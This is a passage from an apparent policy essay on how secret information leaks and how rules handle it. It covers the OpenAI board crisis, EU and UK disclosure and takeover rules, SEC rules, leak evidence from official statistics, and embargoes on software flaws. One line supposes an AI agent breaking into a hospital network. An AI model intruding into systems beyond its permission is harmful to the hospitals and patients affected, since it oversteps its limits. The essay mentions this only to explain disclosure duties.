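Toner told The TED AI Show that the board kept its plan to fire Altman secret because he would "pull out all the stops" to prevent it if he had any inkling. The directors told almost nobody except their lawyers.

Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had sent a 52-page memo criticising Altman only to the independent directors, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learnt of them. He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried that it might leak, but he described this only as a general concern.

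The directors seem to have feared interference most, and a leak mattered mostly because it could have reached Altman. If he had heard early, they might have been unable to dismiss him, so in their case *L* was very large compared with *C*. The case for acting suddenly is much weaker for most developers, because they can usually still release a model after their plans leak.

The distinction matters for notification duties too. A company might announce a model suddenly because it fears a newspaper story, or because it fears that a regulator with thirty days' notice would press it to delay the release. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive applies, and fear of leaks is the more respectable excuse. If the company wants to avoid the regulator, better confidentiality won't persuade it to give notice.

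#### What the haste cost

WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company, but they did so within days. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees in a memo that Altman's dismissal was not for "malfeasance". Fortune (2023) also relays a Forbes report that investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing resources. By Monday afternoon more than 95% of employees had signed a letter threatening to quit, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. The letter attacked the way the board had removed Altman and Brockman, and Field reports that Murati signed it first. On 21 November OpenAI decided to take Altman back.

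Murati's change of sides shows how little one night's notice can achieve. The directors had chosen her as interim chief executive, but she told them she would not serve unless they could make the decision look legitimate. Toner thought only Murati's own support could have done that, and testified that Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind". With a few more days, the directors might have discovered that they did not have her support, but asking her sooner would also have given her longer to warn Altman.

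The board could have kept the dismissal secret without acting so hastily. The directors had discussed it for several weeks without Altman finding out. At the illustrative rate used earlier, keeping the secret among ten people for another week would have added about 1.4 percentage points to the risk of a leak, though the true rate might have been higher in such a tense company. The directors could have used that week to write a fuller explanation and plan their first calls to Microsoft and the staff without telling anyone new. Investigating the complaints properly would have been riskier, because it meant interviewing people who might talk. WilmerHale found that the board had not made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. In his deposition, Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

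More notice might not have saved the board's decision. Altman had powerful supporters, and he could have used any extra days to organise them. Toner thought employees had come to believe the company would be destroyed unless he returned at once, and that some feared retaliation if they opposed him. Some also stood to make a lot of money from an upcoming sale of shares. But Altman testified at the trial that he had warned the directors that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they replied it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026). By then they could no longer change the plan in response to objections or warnings.

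### When fear of a leak brings notice forward

A leak can also hurt a company's relationship with anyone who feels they should have been told first. According to Lopatto, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the board seemed to him "sort of amateur city" when he got no details on why Altman had been fired. A regulator that learns from a newspaper about a model that can hack into hospitals may react much more severely. Belfield worries that surprised governments would restrict the wrong things, which gives companies a reason to avoid surprising them.

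Let *D* be the company's extra loss if the regulator hears the news from the press. In the hospital example, the background leak hazard is 1% a day, so each day of silence adds 0.01*D* to the company's expected loss. Telling ten officials raises the hazard by 0.2% a day, which adds 0.002*L*. The company should therefore brief them sooner if *D* is more than a fifth of *L*, even if it puts no value on the testing and preparation that notice makes possible. With one official instead of ten, the threshold falls to a fiftieth of *L*.

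A company that leaks heavily has even more reason to brief officials early. If the background hazard is 3% a day, briefing ten officials sooner makes sense when *D* is more than a fifteenth of *L*. The same hazard also strengthens the case for a public announcement, so the expectation of leaks makes silence less attractive but doesn't settle whether briefing officials or telling everyone is better. A company can also combine the two by briefing the regulator today and keeping a public statement ready in case the news leaks.

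Lawyers may resist an early briefing. *How to tell the crisis*, a study of companies that disclose their own violations, describes a conflict between governments, which encourage voluntary reports, and organisations, which hesitate or stay silent because they fear the social and legal consequences. This fear should be weaker when a developer describes a new model than when it reports that one of its systems has broken into someone else's network. Promptly telling the regulator about a break-in could spare the company an angry reaction later, but it could also provide the first evidence against the company.

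## How financial rules handle confidential news

Listed companies regularly hold news that would move their share price, such as a planned merger, and statistics offices hold figures that would move whole markets. Regulators have spent decades deciding who may hear such news early and what must happen if it leaks. Their experience is useful for AI because financial leaks often show up in trading records, so researchers can measure how well different kinds of secrecy work.

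### When a company may delay an announcement

Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation (European Union, 2024) requires an *issuer*, a company whose shares or bonds trade on a European market, to inform the public as soon as possible of inside information that directly concerns it. Inside information is precise, not yet public and likely to significantly affect the price of those shares or bonds.

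A company may delay publication on its own responsibility, without anyone's permission, if it meets three conditions. Publishing at once must be likely to harm its legitimate interests, for example by spoiling a negotiation. The delay must not be likely to mislead the public, a condition that changed in June 2026. The company must also be able to keep the information confidential. Once it has published, it must tell its regulator about the delay and explain in writing how it met the conditions, though some countries require the explanation only on request. Giltjes and Pijls (2020) explain in *The subtle relationship between Paragraphs 1, 4, 7 and 8* that the ordinary duty to publish returns if any condition fails.

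A separate rule lets banks delay publishing news that could threaten the financial system, such as the need for an emergency loan from a central bank, if the regulator consents first. The regulator must then check at least once a week that the delay is still justified. If it refuses consent, the bank must publish immediately, so asking for a delay can lead to earlier disclosure.

Article 17 also contains a *leak clause*, a provision setting out in advance what must happen if confidentiality fails. A company that has delayed an announcement must publish as soon as possible once it can no longer ensure confidentiality, even if nobody has identified the leaker. A rumour triggers the clause if it explicitly relates to the delayed information and is accurate enough to indicate that the information is no longer confidential. "Brook is planning something big" would probably not count, but "Brook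 is in talks to sell itself for 280p a share" would if it were true.

The FCA, the British financial regulator, tells companies that delay an announcement to watch the media, and sometimes market prices, for signs of a leak. The FCA thinks a company may be able to ignore a false rumour, but probably can't keep delaying if the rumour is largely accurate. If a company denies every false rumour, people will notice when it doesn't deny a true one, so many companies refuse to comment on any rumour until they have to make an announcement.

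Issuers must also keep *insider lists*, which record everyone with access to the inside information, why they are included, and the date and time they got access. The company must take reasonable steps to make sure that the people listed acknowledge their legal duties in writing, and it must keep the list for at least five years in case the regulator asks for it. A list makes an investigation easier and may discourage leaks by people who know that their names are on it, though it can't stop them from talking. It also shows the company how many people have the information and how many days each has had it, which anyone estimating the added leak risk would need to know. A list's usefulness depends on the company's access controls, however, so it would have been of little use for Google's search data, which any employee could look up.

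### What changed in June 2026

Many secrets develop in stages, and European companies used to have to consider disclosure at each one. In 2005 Daimler announced that its chief executive, Jürgen Schrempp, would leave. He had discussed the idea with the chair of the supervisory board more than two months earlier, and an investor who had sold his shares in the meantime sued. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that an intermediate step in such a process can itself be inside information, so companies had to consider whether each step required them to publish or to document a delay.

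The Listing Act, which the European Union (2024) adopted to reduce such burdens, removed that duty from 5 June 2026. In a drawn-out process, a company now has to publish only the final event. In exchange, the act explicitly requires the company to keep inside information confidential until then, and extends the leak clause to the intermediate steps. A company in merger talks no longer has to justify its silence at each stage, but it must still publish if the talks leak. Trading on the secret remains illegal because the change affects only the duty to disclose, as the law firm A&L Goodbody notes.

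The act also replaced the condition about misleading the public with a narrower test. The delayed information must not contrast with the company's latest public statement on the same matter. For example, a company that has just promised to meet its profit target can't keep quiet after learning that it will miss the target.

A further regulation lists final events and examples of such contrasts. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 16 July, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026), and took effect three days later, according to Mondaq. According to its explanatory text, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2026), the Commission rejected a suggestion that a company applying to a public authority should have to publish only after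 the authority decides. It treated the application itself as a final event. If a listed AI developer in Europe had to apply for a licence to release a model, it might therefore have to publish the fact that it had applied, unless it met the conditions for a delay.

Britain kept the older version of the rules when it left the EU. A&O Shearman's *EU MAR has moved on* describes a widening gap between the British and EU rules, which companies subject to both have to manage.

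### One takeover, from first talks to forced announcement

Bids for British public companies come under a second set of rules, the Takeover Code, which the Takeover Panel writes and enforces. The Code's chapter on announcements opens with a duty of secrecy, and Rule 2.2 sets out when that secrecy must end (Takeover Panel, 2023). The triggers include rumour and speculation about the target company and an "untoward" movement in its share price (Simmons & Simmons, *UK Takeover Code*, 2022).

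Suppose Aldgate, an invented British company, wants to buy its rival Brook, whose shares trade at 200p. On 2 March Aldgate's directors start planning a bid with a bank and a law firm, and begin an insider list. Brook doesn't know about the bid, so if a leak required an announcement, Aldgate would have to make it.

On 10 March Aldgate's chair privately offers Brook's chair 280p a share. Responsibility for an announcement now passes to Brook. Its directors decide that publicity could spoil the talks, record their reasons for delaying and start their own insider list. If they had flatly rejected the offer, responsibility would have gone back to Aldgate, because a target that has said no may not know whether the bidder intends to continue (Takeover Panel, 2022).

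A week later Aldgate wants to sound out lenders. The code requires an announcement before talks extend to more than a very restricted number of people, and the Panel's staff have usually set the limit at six outside parties. Aldgate approaches three lenders and stays within the limit. The rule works like a cap on *n*, the number of recipients in the leak-risk formula, although several people at each party may know.

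By 24 March Brook's shares have risen to 221p. Under the Takeover Panel's *Panel Statement 2022/6* (2022), one of the companies or its adviser should tell the Panel about a possible offer by the time the share price has risen 10%. Brook's bank calls the Panel, which sees that shares across the industry have risen and does not require an announcement. The call gives the Panel confidential notice, so it can judge later price movements knowing that a bid is possible.

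On 26 March a newspaper reports that Aldgate is negotiating to buy Brook for about 280p. Brook's shares jump to 255p. Because the story is specific and accurate, Brook can no longer delay disclosure under the market abuse rules, and the Takeover Code also requires an announcement. The same morning Brook confirms the approach, names Aldgate and warns that there may never be a formal offer.

Once Aldgate is named, it has until 5 p.m. on 23 April, the 28th day after the announcement, to commit to a bid or walk away. A bidder that walks away generally can't return for six months. The Panel can extend the deadline if Brook asks. The deadline gives Aldgate a strong reason to keep its own people quiet, but a leak might help Brook's directors if they want to get rid of Aldgate. A leak clause can therefore reward a leaker who wants the outcome it requires.

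Real takeover approaches can stay secret for weeks. IR Impact's *UK takeover rules under scrutiny* (2011) reports that Smith & Nephew, a British maker of replacement hips, received a $7 billion approach before Christmas 2010, and that Sky News did not report it until January. The case helped prompt a debate about when companies should have to confirm a bid. The 28-day deadline was added to the UK takeover code later that year.

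### Telling some investors before others

American law has no general equivalent of Article 17. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a company that had publicly denied merger talks three times while holding them. The company could lawfully have said nothing, but a false denial could be fraud if the talks were important to investors. A company can therefore say "no comment" when a reporter asks about a rumour, even if the rumour is accurate.

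Stock exchanges go further than the general law. Nasdaq expects listed companies to disclose important news promptly, and may want a clear announcement if rumours or unusual trading suggest that the news has leaked. During the trading day, a company must give the exchange at least ten minutes' warning before it publishes such news, so that staff can decide whether to halt trading. Ten minutes is long enough to make that decision and leaves very little time for a leak.

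The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") in 2000 to stop companies giving favoured analysts important news before everyone else. If a company intentionally gives important non-public information to certain market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, it must tell the public at the same time. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must tell the public promptly, generally within 24 hours of a senior official realising what happened or before trading next opens on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later.

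Regulation FD doesn't apply when the recipient has agreed to keep the information confidential or already owes a duty of trust, as the company's lawyers do. Article 17 has a similar exception. Regulation FD also doesn't cover disclosures to government agencies, so a listed AI developer could send a confidential letter to CAISI without having to publish it.

Staged access needs more care. Suppose the developer of the hospital software model is publicly listed and shows its test results to the security team of a large bank. Another part of the bank may manage investments. The developer could avoid a problem by first getting a written promise of confidentiality, and the bank would have to keep the information from its traders.

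### Early access to official statistics

Governments face a similar problem with figures such as inflation and unemployment, which can move currency prices within seconds. In a *lock-up*, officials let reporters read the figures in a closed room shortly before publication and cut them off from outside contact until the release time. The US Department of Labor long used half-hour lock-ups for its monthly jobs report. This gave reporters time to write an accurate story and let news agencies all publish at the same moment.

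A *pre-release list* works more like advance notice to a regulator. It names the ministers and officials who receive the figures early, at their desks, so they can prepare a response. British rules from 2008 allowed this access up to 24 hours before publication, and the lists for important statistics could include dozens of people.

In June 2017 the UK's National Statistician, John Pullinger, decided to end pre-release access to Office for National Statistics figures from 1 July because he judged that the damage to public trust outweighed the benefit. Other government departments could still give ministers early access to the statistics they produced themselves.

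Lists expose information far more than lock-ups do. Fifty reporters in a half-hour lock-up hold the figures for a combined 25 hours, or about one recipient-day. Fifty officials who have the figures for 24 hours hold them for fifty recipient-days and, unlike the reporters, can use their phones throughout.

### Trading before the news

Researchers have compared the two arrangements by looking for *informed trading*, trades that correctly anticipate news that isn't yet public. Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016), in *Can information be locked up?*, studied trading during the minutes when accredited news agencies already had decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, under embargo. They looked at E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

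For each announcement, the study measured how much the imbalance between traders' buying and selling differed from normal. It then compared this with the *policy surprise*, the difference between what the Federal Reserve announced and what markets had expected. For example, an unexpected interest rate cut usually raises share prices, so unusually heavy buying just before one would suggest that some traders knew about it in advance.

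The imbalances during the embargoes matched the direction of the surprises and helped predict how the market would react. In their 2014 working paper, Bernile and colleagues estimated that informed traders made between $4.5 million and $210.5 million in total across the markets and surprise announcements they examined. The range is wide because nobody can see which trades were informed.

Two comparisons make the result more persuasive. Bernile and colleagues found no informed trading just before the embargoes began. Skilled forecasters would have had little reason to wait until reporters received the decision before trading, but anyone relying on a leak from a news agency would have had to wait. The study also found no informed trading during lock-ups for the American jobs, producer price and GDP figures. This suggests that keeping reporters in a closed room can prevent leaks better than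 relying on their promise of confidentiality, although it's weaker evidence because those figures also differ from interest rate decisions in other ways.

A broader study, *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues, 2019), examined share index and government bond futures around 30 kinds of American economic announcement. Twenty of them moved markets, and nine of the twenty showed substantial informed trading beforehand. About 30 minutes before the release, prices began to move in the direction that the news later justified. This *price drift* made up about 40% of the total price adjustment on average. For example, if a price fell by 10 points before a release and 15 points after it, the drift would be 10 of the 25 points, or 40%.

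The same method showed more drift in Britain. Better Economics' *Good news* (2017) describes Kurov's analysis of the pound and British government bond futures. About half the effect of the figures on prices came in the hour before publication. The Swedish krona showed almost no such movement before Swedish releases, and Sweden didn't give its politicians comparable early access.

If leaks from the pre-release lists caused much of the British drift, they must have been far more common than the earlier illustration of leak risk implies. At the rate used there, fifty people who held each monthly figure for 24 hours would leak one about once every eight years, which could hardly produce that much drift. People may be much more likely to share a secret when someone can profit from it within the hour.

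#### After Britain ended early access

According to Techne's *Documenting information leakages*, the research on American figures prompted The Wall Street Journal to apply the method to the UK and Germany, and statistics offices in both countries then changed their release policies. Researchers could then compare trading before and after a change in who knew the figures in advance.

*Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) examines currency futures and finds strong evidence that, until 2017, informed trading took place before British announcements of consumer prices, industrial production and retail sales. The price drift before these announcements weakened when early access to the data ended. The market's reaction to the announcements also changed in a way consistent with less trading beforehand.

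This is some of the best evidence that giving officials advance notice causes leaks and that shorter lists reduce them, but it has limits. The newspaper articles alone may have scared off traders, since anyone trading on leaked figures in 2017 knew that people were now looking for such trades. Brexit had also changed how the pound responded to economic news.

#### The budget forecast of November 2025

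Shortening the list of recipients does not prevent accidents at the source. On 26 November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent budget forecaster, exposed its full forecast, including the main tax and spending measures, before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, gave her budget speech. Staff had uploaded the document to the OBR's website before publication, believing that nobody outside could open it. But its address followed the same pattern as those of earlier forecasts, and the site did not block people who guessed the address.

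According to the OBR's investigation, someone first opened the document at 11:35 a.m. after trying the address repeatedly that morning. Reuters was reporting the contents by 11:41, and Reeves didn't begin speaking until after 12:30. The pound and government bonds swung as traders read the news. The investigation also found that someone had opened the OBR's March forecast early. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on 1 December.

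The OBR had shared confidential drafts with the Treasury for weeks, but the full document leaked through the OBR's own website. The Mythos files became public in a similar way four months later.

### What price drift can prove

Drift is a statistical pattern that rarely shows whether a single release leaked. Suppose an index typically moves up or down by about 10 points at random in the half-hour before a release, and leaks add an average of 4 points in the direction of the surprise. After one release, nobody could tell the 4 points from chance. Over 60 releases, or five years of monthly figures, the random part of the average shrinks to about 10/√60, or 1.3 points, so an average drift of 4 points would be very hard to explain as chance.

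Even a clear drift doesn't prove a leak, because some traders may be good forecasters. *What Drives Informed Trading Before Public Releases?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) describes a study that predicted the surprise in an announcement using only information that was common knowledge beforehand. The predictions were good enough that skilled forecasting could plausibly explain the drift. Kurov and colleagues also thought their American results might reflect a combination of leaks and superior forecasting based on private data. For example, a fund that counts cars in supermarket car parks could trade correctly on retail sales without speaking to an official.

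Evidence about timing and access helps to distinguish leaks from skilled forecasting, because forecasting skill would not normally start when an embargo begins or fade when a government shortens the list of people with early access. Very occasionally, timing gives nearly direct proof that information got out early. On 18 September 2013, the Federal Reserve surprised investors by leaving its bond-buying programme unchanged. The data firm Nanex found that trading in Chicago reacted right at 2 p.m., a few milliseconds before a signal sent from Washington at that time could have arrived. The decision must have left the embargo room early, although a news agency might have sent it to a computer for release at 2 p.m. without any trader reading it in advance.

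Drift also can't identify a leaker or count leaks, since one official who talks every month could produce as much drift as ten who talk occasionally. A lack of drift doesn't mean a secret was kept, because someone may have leaked it to a person who didn't trade, or who traded in a market the researchers didn't examine.

### Safety information leaves fewer traces

Much of the information in AI safety notices has no obvious market price. If an official told a criminal group which hospital software a new model could break into, the group would probably use the information for an attack rather than to trade stocks. A foreign intelligence service would also have no reason to trade. The most harmful leaks may therefore be the hardest to detect from price data.

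Even where a security exists, the direction of the trade is hard to predict. News that inflation is unexpectedly high usually lowers bond prices, so researchers know which trades to look for. News that a model is dangerously good at hacking might lower its developer's share price because investors fear regulation, or raise it because the model is so capable. When the Mythos draft became public, the shares that visibly fell were those of companies selling cybersecurity products.

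AI developers also make too few comparable announcements. A company that releases six major models would give researchers only six events. In the example with a drift of 4 points, random variation in the average would still be about 4 points, so researchers couldn't distinguish a leak from chance. Release dates are a partial exception, because people bet on them in prediction markets.

A regulator therefore can't conclude from quiet markets that its staff have kept a developer's secrets. It would have to rely more on its own records, such as an insider list and logs of who opened each file. Those parts of the financial system should carry over to AI fairly easily. The lock-up is harder to copy, because reporters need half an hour to write a story while testers need weeks to study a model. An AI regulator could still restrict the most dangerous results to a secure room or a monitored computer.

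### Anthropic and OpenAI as issuers of securities

Securities rules now apply directly to Anthropic, one of the companies that make these decisions. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, were already listed.

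OpenAI, which is still private but plans to list its shares, gave an unusually clear example of announcing news before it could leak. American law lets a company submit draft paperwork for a share sale to the SEC confidentially, and on 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had done so. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," it said in a statement, which Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026) reproduces from the Associated Press.

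OpenAI announced only that the filing existed. The draft, with its financial details, stayed confidential, and the SEC could review it as before. The expected leak therefore did the SEC no harm, because its review didn't depend on the public being unaware of the filing. The hospital software case is much harder because early publicity would help attackers. Announcing the filing may have been a small disadvantage for OpenAI, which then had to explain a delay in public. In September, Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 because of the company's safety and alignment work (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

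Because the two companies differ in status, the same safety news can have different consequences at each. In the table, "material" means important to a reasonable investor.

| Event | Anthropic, listed in the US | OpenAI, not listed |
|---|---|---|
| It sends test results to a government evaluator in confidence | No duty to publish under Regulation FD | No duty to publish under Regulation FD |
| It shows material test results to a fund manager who has not promised confidentiality | Must publish at the same time | Regulation FD does not apply |
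| Its tests reveal a dangerous capability | No specific SEC filing, but Nasdaq may expect prompt disclosure if the finding is material | No such duty |
| Hackers steal a model and the theft is material | Must file a public report with the SEC | No such filing |
| It misleads investors about safety | May be liable for fraud | May be liable for fraud |

Fraud law covers half-truths as well as lies. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule over pure silence, but can sue if an omission makes a company's statements misleading. A developer that tells investors its new model passed every safety test could be liable if it leaves out a serious failure. It would be safer under this rule if it said nothing about the tests, so the rule can discourage disclosures that would benefit the public.

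A listing may also give dishonest recipients more reason to misuse a notice. An official who reads a confidential letter about an Anthropic model could now use it to trade the company's shares. But insider trading is a crime, and brokers keep records of who trades, which may make this kind of misuse easier to catch.

#### The cyber-incident report

American listed companies report important events to the SEC on the public Form 8-K. Item 1.05, which the SEC adopted in 2023, covers cybersecurity incidents. A company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material. If it is, the company must file within four business days of deciding. The report describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but can leave out technical details that would hamper the company's response.

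The US Attorney General can postpone the filing by up to 30 days if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and then by up to another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a national security risk can justify a final 60 days, for a total of 120. Any longer delay needs the SEC's agreement. Unlike Article 17, Item 1.05 has no clause that ends the delay if the news leaks.

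AT&T's case shows that delaying disclosure can work. In April 2024 the company learnt that hackers claimed to have copied its call records, which turned out to cover nearly all its mobile customers. The Department of Justice approved delays on 9 May and 5 June, giving investigators more time to work before the public knew. AT&T filed its report on 12 July, twelve weeks after it first heard of the theft.

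Critics think the normal deadline is too short. In 2025, American banking associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, arguing that early publication interferes with repairs and with confidential reports to the authorities. Criminals can also exploit the deadline. In November 2023, shortly before the rule took effect, the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to report the attack.

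Item 1.05 is also limited to incidents that threaten the company's own information systems or the data on them. The theft of an Anthropic model would qualify if it were material, but the discovery that a model can design a new kind of cyberattack would not. If one of Anthropic's AI agents broke into a hospital network without harming Anthropic's own systems, the incident would be the hospital's, and Anthropic might have nothing to file under Item 1.05.

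## How embargoes on software flaws hold and break

Software security is closer to the hospital case than finance is, because its secrets are ways to do harm. Security researchers report flaws privately before publishing them, a practice they call *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, and they have argued for decades about how long the private period should last. In November 2026 Google's flaw-finding team and Anthropic both announced that they would cut it from 90 days to as little as 30, because AI had made flaws much harder to keep secret.

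### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers on 1 June that anyone on the internet can log in to a hospital scheduling program without a password. She sends the maker a private report with steps for reproducing the problem. The maker's security staff *triage* the report, which means they check that the flaw is real, work out which versions have it and judge how urgent it is. Programmers then write a fix and test that it doesn't break anything else. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps quiet in the meantime. On 10 July the maker releases the fix, or *patch*, with a short warning to customers, and the researcher publishes the technical details then or a few weeks later.

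Details of the flaw are useful even after the patch is out. They give hospitals the reason they need to interrupt their systems and install it, and they let other programmers check their own code for the same mistake.

Without a deadline, the maker could leave the flaw unfixed for years, since it does the maker little harm while customers don't know about it. The researcher usually can't repair someone else's product, so she can only threaten to publish. Willis (2020), writing for Google's flaw-finding team, Project Zero, said the main aim of its deadlines over the previous five years was faster patches. The team allowed only seven days if attackers were already using a flaw, because by then secrecy mostly keeps the victims from knowing about it.

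From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero ordinarily gave the maker 90 days to produce a patch, plus 30 days for users to install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch released on day 47, after which the team published the details of the flaw on day 77. A maker that released a patch on day 89 therefore had until day 119 before the details came out. A maker that had no patch by day 90 normally lost the extra month, so attackers could get the details before a patch was available, even if the maker was only a few days late.

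Some finders set no date for publication. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, commits to no strict timeline. OpenAI usually publishes only with the maker's consent, but reserves the right to publish without it if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the maker has not acted diligently. This is easier on open-source projects run by a few volunteers, but it leaves a slow maker unsure whether OpenAI would really publish without its consent.

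In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of earlier public notice (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publicly names the maker that received the report, the affected product and the date the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. One entry in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* records a report to Apple about "macOS Frameworks" on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The notices are mainly for companies that build the affected component into their own products. These companies often learn late that a fix exists, and early notice lets them ask for it.

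Willis expected the list to draw some unwelcome attention to unfixed flaws, but thought it too vague to help attackers much. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) argued that Google benefits when people lose confidence in a competitor's products, so the policy is credible only if the team treats Google's products the same way. By that reader's count, half of the flaws on the list were in Google's own products.

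### When many organisations need the same fix

The scheduling program has one maker, but a flaw in Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, affects dozens of makers. Companies and volunteer groups package Linux into versions called *distributions*, such as Ubuntu and Debian, and each has to prepare its own update. If one publishes on Monday and another isn't ready until Friday, attackers have four days to learn about the flaw from the first one's patch and use it against the second one's customers. The distributions therefore all need to hear about the flaw early, keep it secret, and publish their updates together.

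Operating system distributions share reports of undisclosed flaws through a private mailing list. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days and asks for fewer than seven where possible. Members may share a report only with colleagues who need it to prepare the fix and who have accepted the same terms. They may not even hint at the flaw to customers. A distribution can join only if it has a public record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming known, because a slower one would gain little from early notice. The list's messages may become public after the embargo, which lets outsiders check how members behaved.

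The rules also require a member that leaks information to immediately tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, investigate, and then explain how far the information spread and what will prevent a repeat. Another member has the job of watching public channels for early disclosures.

The leak formula shows why the limit is so short. Twenty organisations receive Linux reports through the list. If three people at each read them, sixty people know the secret. At the illustrative rate of 0.0002 per person per day, the chance of a leak is about 15% over 14 days and 66% over 90 days.

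A short limit on an embargo works only if most of the repair is already done. *Security bugs*, a page in the documentation for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), advises people not to contact Linux distributions until the kernel's developers have accepted a fix. The kernel's security team will then hold back the fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. The team signs no confidentiality agreements because it isn't a formal body that could enter into one.

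In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Solar Designer (2023) acknowledged that the list's 14-day limit on embargoes might be too short for many processor flaws. He was glad that almost nobody had brought such flaws to the list, and attributed that to luck.

### Embargoes that broke because the fix was public

Meltdown and Spectre, the best known of those processor flaws, let a program read data that should have been off limits, such as another program's passwords. Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about its findings on 1 June 2017, and other researchers found the same flaws independently. Fixing them meant changing operating systems, cloud services and the processors' internal code, so the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months after the first report, and Project Zero made an exception to its deadline.

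Linux developers work in public, and that autumn they began rushing through a large change to how the kernel separates its memory from that of ordinary programs. The change slowed computers down, and they gave no convincing reason for the hurry. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list that his company's chips didn't need the change, and mentioned the processor feature that caused the flaw. Outsiders put these clues together, and on 2 January the technology site The Register reported a serious flaw in Intel processors. Google published the details the next day, six days earlier than planned.

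Outsiders inferred the flaw from repairs that the people keeping it secret had made in the open, so the embargo ended without anyone having to leak it. Some organizations that might have used a warning got none. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke, although it had told several large customers.

An almost identical failure happened much faster in 2026. On 29 and 30 April, security researcher Hyunwoo Kim privately reported two Linux flaws that together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*, titled after the name Kim gave the pair, reports that he also sent patches to a public mailing list. On 7 May he gave the distributions the details and an attack program, under an embargo until 12 May. The same day, a developer known as SiCk published an attack on one of the flaws.

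*Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) explains that the attack could be worked out from a fix in the public code, after another researcher had pointed out the fix's significance. The disclosure had looked like a leak from the private list, but SiCk had no contact with anyone under the embargo and didn't know it existed. "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into," the developer told iTnews (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). In an earlier debate on the same public mailing list, a contributor named Jason argued that attackers who read code changes have the information as soon as the fix appears, so the embargo delays only the official announcement.

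According to Kim's timeline, quoted in the forum thread *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, he and the distributions had agreed what to do if a third party published an attack during the five days. Under that agreement, Kim released everything on 7 May with the distributions' consent. But SiCk had exposed only one of the flaws, and the other had no patch yet. Users could protect themselves by switching off parts of the system, though this disabled some encrypted connections and a shared file system. Publishing at once gave users that advice, but it also revealed the second flaw to attackers. A more careful agreement might have kept the two disclosures separate, if the distributions could have explained one flaw without pointing to the other.

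### Microsoft's partner programme

A recipient can also break an embargo deliberately. The longest record of suspected cases comes from the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Since 2008, Microsoft has told selected security companies about flaws shortly before it releases patches, so their products can block attacks from the first day. Red Hot Cyber (2025) puts the membership at about 100 companies, a dozen of them Chinese. The Wire China (2025) reports that most members get 24 hours' notice, while a smaller, vetted group gets up to two weeks.

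Microsoft has publicly identified a leaker only once, in 2012. On 13 March that year it patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. Within days, code that exploited the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised data from his confidential report in the code, along with a label that seemed to come from Microsoft's security team. Microsoft expelled Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, a Chinese partner, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. According to Cyber Security News, another Chinese member, Qihoo 360, later left the programme because of a US government trade blacklist, not a leak.

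The evidence of a leak in 2021 is much weaker. Microsoft told partners about flaws in Exchange, its email server, on 23 February and released patches on 2 March. Attacks multiplied in the last days of February. Reporters learnt that Microsoft was investigating whether a partner had leaked the notice, but Microsoft announced no culprit. Moneyoval counts this as one of three major breaches of the programme and links suspected leaks to Hafnium, the Chinese group that Microsoft blamed for the first attacks. But security companies traced Hafnium's attacks back to early January, seven weeks before the notice, so a leak could explain the later surge but not how Hafnium learnt of the flaws.

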